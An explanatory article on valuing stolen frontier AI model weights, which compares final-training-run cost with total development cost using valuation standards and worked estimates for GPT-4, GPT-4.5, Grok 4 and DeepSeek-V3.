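# Final training run cost or total development cost: how to value stolen frontier AI model weights

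## What is the replacement value of a stolen AI model?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them, and anyone with the file that holds them and enough hardware can run the model. Many companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time) keep these files secret. People often value a stolen file at what it would cost to make the model again, which is roughly what they mean by the model's replacement value.

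The cost of making a model again can mean either the computing bill for the one training run that produced the weights or everything the developer spent to create them, including small-scale experiments, failed runs, data work, testing and salaries. The two figures can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same model.

### How a developer makes the weights, and why a copy works

Researchers start by training and comparing many small models before they commit to an expensive run. A typical experiment is the ablation, which removes or changes one ingredient of a model or its training, such as a data source, to see what it contributes. Other staff meanwhile collect and clean the training data. The developer then pre-trains the model, which learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text and other material. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds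 of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, and rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, until it is fit for use. The final training run is the run, from pre-training through post-training, that produces the released version. Some earlier runs will have crashed or produced disappointing models.

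During training, the computer repeatedly makes a prediction, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Only the final weights matter afterwards. To answer a question, the computer turns it into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces the next fragment of a word (a token). This calculation doesn't use the training data or the abandoned experiments, so a thief with the weights file can run the model without them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from attackers while a model is in service, describes the weights as the developer's accumulated investment in "a compact, executable form".

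This is also why RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights and mostly left aside the rest of the system. The first reason it gives is that producing the weights requires all of the costly inputs to a model, so an attacker who cannot steal them has to assemble all of those inputs to reproduce them. An attacker who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the design of the network, which the weights file itself may reveal) and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The second reason is that weights are more practical to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and few people need to read them in full, so a company has a fair chance of guarding them, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture.

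A short answer costs half a cent at 2024 rates. A thief who wants to serve millions of customers needs a data centre, which is a substantial expense, but this is a cost of using the model that the owner also has to pay.

Stealing weights differs from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A distiller can work through the ordinary customer interface and never obtains the weights, so they still have to train their own model, which may be a poor imitation.

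### Four amounts that get confused

Unlike the owner of a stolen car, the owner of stolen weights still has them and can keep selling access. Four sums that might otherwise be similar therefore differ: what the owner spent, what the owner loses, what the thief saves, and the harm done to everyone else.

The owner's total development cost covers the final training run plus experiments, failed runs, data work, evaluation and staff. The owner spent this money before the theft and would have spent it anyway.

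The owner loses exclusivity, and the value of that loss depends on what the thief does with the model. *CloakLM* argues that a competitor can serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost and so wipe out the original provider's advantage entirely. That may be close to right for a company whose only product is one model, but it seems too strong as a general rule. The owner keeps its customers, its staff and its next model, and a rival that openly sells a stolen model risks a lawsuit. If a spy agency runs its copy in secret, the owner may not lose any sales.

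The avoided cost is what a thief no longer has to spend because of the theft, so it depends on who the thief is. A laboratory that already has a model nearly as good saves little. A criminal gang that would never have trained a frontier model avoids no spending, although it gains a great deal.

The harm a stolen model could do to others has no fixed relation to its replacement value, and a model that was cheap to train could still do great damage. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind the weights report and co-wrote it, was most concerned about someone using a stolen model "to do something terrible". The developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's machines, and the thief can train away any restraints built into it.

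Estimates of the cost of a theft can vary widely depending on what they measure. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $500 million on a model, of which $50 million goes to the final training run. A rival copies the weights, which saves it the $120 million it would have spent to build something as good, and the owner loses $30 million of contracts to that rival. The copy then leaks further, and fraudsters use it to steal $200 million from the public. A newspaper could report the $500 million, the $120 million, the $30 million or the $200 million as "the cost of the theft".

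### What valuers mean by replacement cost

Valuers have long had to price assets with no ready market, and one of their standard methods starts from cost. Many of them follow the rules published by the non-profit International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), currently *IVS effective 31 January 2025* (2024). Its cost approach assumes that a buyer will pay no more for an asset than it would cost to buy or build an equally useful one, unless doing so would involve undue time, inconvenience or risk.

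Valuers have two main ways to work out that cost. Reproduction cost is the cost of making an exact copy of the asset by the original route. Replacement cost is the cost today of obtaining something equally useful by the cheapest available route. The IVSC generally treats replacement cost as the relevant one, because buyers pay for what an asset does. The valuer then reduces either figure for obsolescence, which can be physical wear, functional inefficiency compared with a modern equivalent, or losses from outside causes such as falling demand.

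For example, an exact replica of a school from 1900 with massive brick walls, carved stone and very high ceilings would cost $30 million, while a modern school with the same number of classrooms would cost $12 million. Estates Gazette's *Homing in on valuation methodology* starts with the cost of the modern equivalent, deducts for the age and obsolescence of the real building, and adds the value of the land. If the old school is halfway through its life, the deduction for age is $6 million. If its extra heating bills over its remaining years amount to $1 million in today's money, that is deducted too, which leaves $5 million plus the value of the land.

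A valuer who starts from the replica should reach a similar value, because the $18 million by which its cost exceeds that of the modern school is a form of functional obsolescence (IVSC calls it excess capital cost) and has to be deducted. Quoting $30 million without that deduction is a mistake, and anyone who presents what a two-year-old model cost to train as its value today makes the same one.

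The case for using replacement cost to value AI models looks strong. IVSC observes that software generally derives its value from its function, not its exact lines of code. Weights are similar, because a buyer who wants a capable model doesn't need those exact weights if another set would perform as well. The standards allow for an exception when only a replica will do. For example, an attacker who wants to search for weaknesses in the model that a bank or an army uses needs that exact model.

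Weights do not wear out, so the deduction has to come from obsolescence. IVAS's *Valuation of Intangible Assets*, guidance from a valuers' body in Singapore, lists the arrival of newer and more advanced alternatives among the risks a valuer should consider, and in AI they arrive quickly. Rodriguez and Harris record that when Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models limits what a stolen one is worth, he said it depends on the purpose. In a race between countries newer models matter, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. For misuse they hardly matter, since a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears. Obsolescence therefore reduces the thief's commercial saving much faster than it reduces the harm to others.

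The cost approach has limits here. IVSC gives it significant weight where, for instance, a buyer could recreate the asset so quickly that they would not pay a large premium to have it immediately, or where the asset does not directly earn income and its unique nature rules out the other approaches. A frontier model takes months to recreate and may earn a great deal, so a valuer pricing one for sale would also want to consider its future income and might use cost mainly as a check. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) repeats these rules, so the next edition will probably keep them. Its glossary separates cost (the expenditure needed to acquire or create an asset) from market value (what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller) and investment value (what the asset is worth to a particular owner or prospective owner). Since a theft has no willing seller, the thief's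 gain is closest to investment value, which is another reason it varies from thief to thief.

### The two rival measures

The narrow measure counts only the cost of the final training run. Analysts usually measure the run in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. They multiply the GPU-hours by a rental price or, if the developer owns its chips, calculate the amortised cost, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the narrow measure when it reported a cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model.

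People can calculate the cost of the final training run, sometimes from outside the company, and that cost is closely tied to the stolen model. Much of a developer's research also serves the next model, which makes it a joint cost, with no single correct way to divide it among the models. If the owner includes all of that research in its claim for one stolen model, and does the same when a second is stolen, it will have claimed for the same research twice.

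The broad measure is total development cost. The first argument for it is that the developer needed all the earlier runs to know which final run to do. RAND describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms, computing power and other resources. IVSC's valuation rules also tend to support this measure, since they require the cost approach to capture every cost that a typical participant would incur, including overheads. But IVSC also tells valuers to adjust for "atypical or exceptional costs" that would not arise in creating an equivalent. Any competent rival would have had some of the failed runs, but others were blunders or taught lessons that the field has since learned for free, and a second builder would not pay for those. Much of the disagreement over which measure to use is about how many runs a second builder could avoid.

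Outsiders rarely know a company's total development cost, so they often estimate it from research compute, which is all the computing used for research and development, including final training runs but excluding serving customers. The total-to-final-run ratio is research compute divided by the compute used for the final run or runs, both measured in dollars unless stated otherwise. A company that spends $500 million on research compute, $50 million of it on final runs, has a ratio of ten. Total development cost also includes staff and purchased data, which the ratio leaves out.

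Nevo's best-known remark on the subject uses both measures, with the training cost as a minimum and the rest of the development cost added to it. He told Rodriguez and Harris that whoever gets the weights will "bypass at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably a lot more in talent and infrastructure that the direct training cost leaves out. As evidence he cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Neither figure quite reaches "hundreds of millions", so his minimum also depends on his point that costs were rising rapidly. Elsewhere in the interview he calls the weights "worth" at least hundreds of millions. This is a different claim, because avoiding a cost saves money only for a thief who would otherwise have paid it, while the value of the weights depends on who holds them and for what purpose.

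### Who needs the number

IVSC requires a valuation to suit its intended use. IVAS lists lending, tax, financial reporting, litigation and mergers among the uses for valuations of intangible assets. For stolen weights, three groups have the most at stake.

For security planners deciding how much protection is enough, what a thief saves by stealing the model matters most, because it indicates how much effort an attacker might reasonably put in. RAND's report, written for security teams and policymakers, sorts attackers partly by budget. After a theft, a judge in a trade secret case may have to put a figure on the owner's loss or the thief's gain, and the two can lead to very different awards.

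*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important priority. The agenda also calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. To judge how much public money these measures warrant, a government has to compare the company's loss from a theft, which is roughly what the company will pay to prevent it, with the loss to everyone else. Neither the cost of the final training run nor the total development cost measures either loss.

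## How is the cost of a final training run worked out?

The cost of a final training run is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the cost of one GPU-hour. Many developers no longer disclose how long they trained or how many chips they used, so outsiders have to infer the hours. The hourly cost depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. On average, estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as estimates for a company that owns its chips, but a newcomer that wants to own them has to buy a whole cluster (thousands of chips wired together to train one model) before it can begin.

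Most public estimates trace back to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways to price a run and applies them to the largest models released by the end of 2023.

### Counting the GPU-hours

When a developer states how many chips it used and for how long, the count takes one multiplication: 1,000 chips running for 100 days make 2.4 million GPU-hours. Otherwise an analyst has to work backwards from the amount of arithmetic in the run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models:

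Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, explains the factor of six. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, only those weights are counted.

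The next step converts the arithmetic into time:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30–50% in a large run, because chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Cottier and colleagues record that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 1.16 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each running at 150 trillion operations per second, or 48% of its peak of 312 trillion. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. An analyst who knew only the FLOP and the type of chip would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30% gives 1.9 million GPU-hours and a guess of 50% gives 1.1 million, so this guess alone can change the estimated cost of the run by a factor of 1.7.

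### Three ways to put a price on the run

The quickest method uses rental prices:

Rental cost = GPU-hours × rental price per GPU-hour

Cottier and colleagues asked for a few quotes and found that cloud providers will charge well below their list prices. The researchers therefore used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted a few months. They still expect this method to overstate what most frontier developers pay, since those developers tend to own their chips or have private deals.

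The second method gives the amortised cost for a developer that owns its chips. The chips lose value during the run, mainly because newer chips do more for the same price. The method adds this loss to the cost of electricity.

The calculation starts with what the developer paid per chip, including the equipment around it. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Together these double it, so an A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 cost about $30,000 as part of a working cluster. The next formula reduces that sum for the time between the chip's arrival on the market and the start of training:

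Value at start = cost per chip ÷ e^(r × ln 10 × years since the chip became available)

Here r is 0.14, the rate (in factors of ten per year) at which performance per dollar had been improving. After one year the $30,000 has fallen to 72% of its original value, or about $22,000. The last step charges the run for the part of a year that it used:

Amortised hardware cost = value at start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

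Since r × ln 10 is about 0.32, a full year of training costs about 32% of the hardware's starting value. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 80 cents an hour for the A100 in this example. An exact calculation gives 28% for the full year, but the gap is smaller for a run of a few months.

The electricity comes on top:

Energy cost = GPU-hours × maximum power per chip × share of the maximum drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price

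The power is in kilowatts and includes each chip's share of the server. GPUs draw about 75% of their maximum power during training, and cooling and power distribution add about 10% in the most efficient data centres. Energy averaged 9% of the amortised total cost for the models Cottier and colleagues studied.

The third method ignores the hours altogether:

Purchase cost = cost per chip × number of chips

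The amortised and purchase methods leave out the cost of buildings, data-centre staff and interest on any loan. A cloud company has to set prices that cover all of these and leave a profit, which probably explains much of the difference in cost between renting and owning.

### GPT-4 at three prices

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated its amortised cost and the purchase price of its hardware. The rental figure of $78 million comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Nevo quoted this figure, and Smart AI Trends (2026) repeats it.

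| Method | Estimate for GPT-4 | 90% interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million | Cost of the run to a developer that owns the chips |
| Rental | $78 million | Not given | Cost of the run to a developer that rents them |
| Purchase | $800 million | $400 million to $1.6 billion | Money needed before the run can start |

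The purchase price is 20 times the amortised cost because the run used up only a small part of the cluster's useful life. A developer that starts training a year after its chips were released and finishes in 80 days uses up about 5% of what it paid for them. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed a different figure of $100 million, which may cover more than the final run.

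Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised costs for studying the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and purchase costs for judging how much capital a newcomer needs. For stolen weights, the right figure depends on what hardware the thief has.

A thief who would otherwise have rented chips saves the rental cost, which is about $78 million for GPT-4. If the thief already owns a suitable cluster, the saving depends on how else it could use the chips. They lose value whether or not they are training a model, so the theft doesn't save that money, but it does free them for a few months. If they would then sit idle, the thief saves only the electricity, probably a few million dollars. If the thief can train something else on them or rent them out, those months are worth close to the market rent. The amortised cost of $40 million lies between these two values and seems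 a reasonable default when nobody knows what the thief would have done with the chips.

Some thieves can't rent a cluster, for instance because export controls or sanctions shut them out of foreign clouds. To train GPT-4 themselves, they would have had to raise $800 million. Stealing the weights would not have saved them most of that money, because they would still have owned a fairly new cluster after the run. But it would have spared them from having to raise the money and obtain the chips, which may have been the whole obstacle for a few of them. The sums have since grown, and a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026 costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

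For Google's Gemini Ultra, the choice of method changes the estimate even more. The Stanford estimate that Smart AI Trends repeats is $191 million, while Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost at $30 million. At rental prices Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4, but at amortised prices it cost less, mainly because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that one costs Google about $5,000, whereas a GPU as fast as the TPU v4 would have sold for about $12,000. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so a thief couldn't have bought them at Google's cost, and the rental figure is the better guide to how much they would have saved by stealing Gemini Ultra.

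### How far off the estimates could be

The intervals in the table come from a simulation in which Cottier and colleagues varied every input at once. For models trained on GPUs, the true amortised cost has a 90% chance of lying between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. For models trained on TPUs, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times, which puts Gemini Ultra between $6 million and $150 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of three, and from the price of the hardware. The assumed rate of depreciation matters much less. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 reduced costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%.

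GPT-4's chip-hours are especially uncertain because OpenAI never published them. Epoch AI's database relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" compute estimate, meaning it could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. That range is probably too wide for GPT-4, because Altman's own figure is within a factor of three of both estimates of the run's cost.

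Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against real spending for only two models. OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, trained for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. The whole BLOOM project cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. The amortised method was too low both times, while the rental method was too low for OPT-175B and too high for BLOOM. Two fairly small models from 2022 aren't enough to show how well either method works at the frontier, but they do suggest treating an amortised figure as nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

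### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP, so it estimated the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price directly. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, along with an outside estimate, suggested between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that the rental price was $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

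The natural midpoint for ranges like these is the geometric mean, the square root of the low end times the high end, because errors in a product multiply: half the true value is as big a miss as double. The midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Multiplying the three low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ends gives $1.2 billion. That range is too wide, because the cost would reach either end only if all three guesses were badly wrong in the same direction. If the three are independent and log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the cost has an 80% chance of being between roughly $200 million and $750 million.

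Other evidence fits a figure of about $400 million for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that all the final runs behind OpenAI's releases of that period cost about $500 million in total, and GPT-4.5 was by far the largest of them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) places GPT-4.5 slightly below xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. The article's main text also mentions $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but only as a round number in a worked example.

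### Did the billion-dollar run arrive?

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate hardly depends on the method, even though the individual costs do. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027, which matches growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023.

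In a late-2024 interview that Marketing AI Institute summarised, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that training runs already cost around a billion dollars and would cost a few billion in 2025.

The public estimates for 2025 are lower. The highest is for Grok 4, which came out in July. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, a figure that relies on vague public statements by xAI. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, this would cost $490 million, and adding up depreciation and power gives the same total. The two methods differed by a factor of two for GPT-4. They may agree here because Epoch used a market rental rate, while the older estimates used cloud companies' published prices. The $490 million estimate is above the roughly $310 million that the 2.4-fold trend implies for July 2025.

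Other leading models of the time were much cheaper. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Amodei gave a similar figure for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 despite being the better model. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods, which could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. A thief would therefore have gained more by stealing GPT-5, even though its final run probably cost less.

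Much less information is available for 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time, data size or number of weights of several of their largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also reports limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. As of July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. The writer Dror Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's database in *The price of the frontier*. In July 2026 he put its cost at roughly ten times GPT-4's, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying on the 2.4-fold trend would have required about 18 times GPT-4's cost.

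With less than a month to go, no public estimate confirms the projection, but it has probably come true. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Even at the older rate of 2.4-fold, a successor to Grok 4 would have passed $1 billion around May 2026. Enough hardware exists for a run of that size. At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, which the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could supply in two weeks. Developers can also afford it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of serving customers. The main reason for doubt is GPT-5, which showed that a developer can sometimes get a better model from a smaller run.

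The amortisation formula assumes that chips steadily lose value, but Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year as demand outran supply. With that increase, the GPU-hours behind Grok 4 would cost about $640 million to rent, compared with $490 million at 2025 prices.

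## What did DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.6 million cover and leave out?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It leaves out experiments, earlier models, data work and salaries. DeepSeek made this clear when it published the figure in December 2024, but many people who repeated the figure did not. Critics replied with figures of up to $1.6 billion, the estimated price of all the company's servers. That is even further from the cost of developing one model. V3 probably cost a few tens of millions of dollars to develop, not counting the earlier models it built on.

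### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

V3 has 671 billion weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) splits the run into three stages and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

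| Stage | What happens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | The length of text it can handle rises from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | Worked examples and rewards make it fit for use | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

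The whole run would have kept the 2,048 chips busy for about 57 days.

The reported GPU-hours are plausible. At six operations per weight per token, training 37 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the pre-training hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the reported hours don't require exceptional efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted a similar total, 2.5 million GPU-hours, using its own formulas.

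These checks show only that the hours fit the model's size and the amount of data. Anyone can verify the size from the published weights, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pointed this out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but still accepted the $6 million figure.

The $2 hourly price is an assumption, and DeepSeek probably didn't pay it to anyone. The company mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumed a price of about $1.16 an hour, which would lower the cost of the run to about $3.2 million.

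### What DeepSeek left out

Directly after the total, DeepSeek stated that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

Some of those experiments appear later in the same document. DeepSeek tested three of V3's features: predicting two tokens at a time, a new way of spreading work evenly across the parts of the network, and 8-bit arithmetic. For each feature, it trained one model with the feature and one without at two sizes, about 16 billion and about 230 billion weights, for a total of 12 training runs.

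By the same formula, these 12 runs used about 19% as much computing as V3's pre-training, so they would have cost roughly $1 million. This estimate assumes the models in the 8-bit test used as many weights per token as the others, and that no run was used in two comparisons. In a thirteenth run, DeepSeek tried a coarser form of 8-bit arithmetic and training broke down. Researchers tend to publish the experiments that support their final design, so the total cost of experiments was probably much larger.

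DeepSeek also drew on its earlier models. Two of V3's main design features came from DeepSeek-V2, and Patel and colleagues report that one of them, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, took a team several months. For post-training, DeepSeek used its V2.5 model to write answers to everyday questions and paid people to check them. The examples in mathematics, coding and logic came from an internal version of R1, a model that DeepSeek was training to reason at length before answering. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training equal less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, so they can hardly include the computing used to create that model.

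The figure also excludes salaries and any help DeepSeek got for free. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia's records showed its staff had helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency, according to NTD's *Nvidia Helped Chinese DeepSeek AI Firm Now Linked to Military* (2026). Another company trying to build the same model might have to do that work itself.

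Failed attempts at the final run can be a large expense, but DeepSeek seems to have spent little on them. It reported that it never had to roll back to an earlier saved copy of the weights to recover from a training problem.

### How the exclusion got lost

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The public took far more notice the next month, when DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. By then many people had attributed V3's cost to R1. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, later wrote that one of the most shocking claims was that R1 had cost just $6 million to build. It explained that the figure covered only a final training run, but attributed it to R1 instead of V3.

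Bank of America called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although DeepSeek's report had disclosed that omission. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that "the cited numbers are not yet true", but added a note that he mostly meant the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit about what the figure excluded.

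*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, still lists $5.576 million as V3's cost in a table of models. That amount would pay for one training run, but only if a government already knew exactly what to do and nothing went wrong.

### Cheaper than what?

People often compared V3's $6 million with the billions of dollars that American AI companies spend. Amodei objected that this compares the cost of training one model with the spending of a whole company. He instead compared models' training costs with each other, and companies' total spending with each other.

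Amodei put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than the leading American models, a gap he equated to about a factor of two in training cost. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as its American rivals, so he concluded that V3's cost was at best in line with the trend.

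Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his essay argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down V3. His distinction between the two kinds of cost is still right. V3 also took much less compute to train than a model from Meta, which has no such stake in the argument about Sonnet. Lambert notes that Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3.

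Amodei based his view of DeepSeek's total spending on reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20. He put the chips' cost at around $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the source of the 50,000 figure, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. Lambert put a year of DeepSeek's operations at closer to $500 million. Gregory Allen cited the SemiAnalysis estimate for servers in *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a US House subcommittee. He said it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of hundreds of earlier experiments.

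The $5.6 million includes $248,000 for context extension and post-training, though Allen describes it as the cost of pre-training alone, as do Patel and colleagues. The mistake makes little difference for V3, but it would matter for a model with long and expensive post-training.

### Testing the critics' figures

The $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a fleet of servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. Patel and colleagues write that the two companies use the servers for trading, research, training and serving customers. V3's final run used 2,048 of some 50,000 chips for 57 days, or about 0.6% of the fleet's annual capacity, and DeepSeek still had the servers afterward.

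The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures are consistent. At the depreciation rate used earlier for amortised costs, servers lose about 32% of their value in a year, or roughly $510 million for the whole fleet. V3's share of that is about $3.3 million. Electricity and other running costs would bring the total closer to the $5.6 million rental figure. This estimate assumes all the chips were worth the same, although the H800s were probably worth more than the H20s.

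Patel and colleagues don't state what period the $944 million covers, but it is probably several years. If it were one year, running each of the 50,000 chips would cost about $2.15 an hour, more than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800. If it covers four years, V3's share is about $1.5 million, and the final run cost DeepSeek just under $5 million in all.

Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a profound threat to U.S. national security* reported that R1 had "set the company back a whopping $1.6 billion in hardware". This is the opposite of the mistake about the $6 million. It assigns the cost of every server the company owns to one model, and the same reasoning would assign that full cost to V3, V2 or the hedge fund's trading software as well.

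Lambert's $500 million is a better kind of figure because it measures the cost of running DeepSeek for a year instead of a stock of equipment. But it is too high for V3 alone, because in 2024 that spending also paid for V2, V2.5, the early versions of R1 and a chatbot with many users.

Lambert also estimated that the computing for V3's own pre-training experiments was likely two to four times the reported amount. That would be $11 million to $22 million for the experiments, or $17 million to $28 million with the final run. He based this on common practice, not on inside knowledge of DeepSeek. He does have experience of how runs add up, since his own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training of one model, Tülu 3.

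A simple calculation helps to judge whether his estimate is reasonable. Renting V3's cluster for a full year would cost:

2,048 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $36 million

That is enough for more than six runs as long as V3's. The experiments in Lambert's estimate and the final run would together fill the cluster for about six to nine months, which is believable because V3 came out in December and its predecessor in May.

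Lambert also counted 139 technical authors on V3's report and thought that employing them could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Adding $10 million for staff brings his estimate to $27 million to $38 million, and the cost of a full year of the cluster to $46 million. A total development cost of $30 million to $45 million, five to eight times the reported figure, therefore seems reasonable. It could be higher if DeepSeek ran many experiments on its other chips or paid its researchers very well. Patel and colleagues mention reports of salaries above $1.3 million for promising candidates. The $30 million to $45 million range also leaves out the research behind V2, which V3 shares with other models.

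### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no computing figures when it released R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected the company was hiding how many chips it had. Amodei thought R1 was probably very cheap to make for a company that already had V3.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put R1's training cost at $294,000. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. This supports Amodei's guess about the training itself, though a low cost for the successful runs doesn't rule out high spending on experiments.

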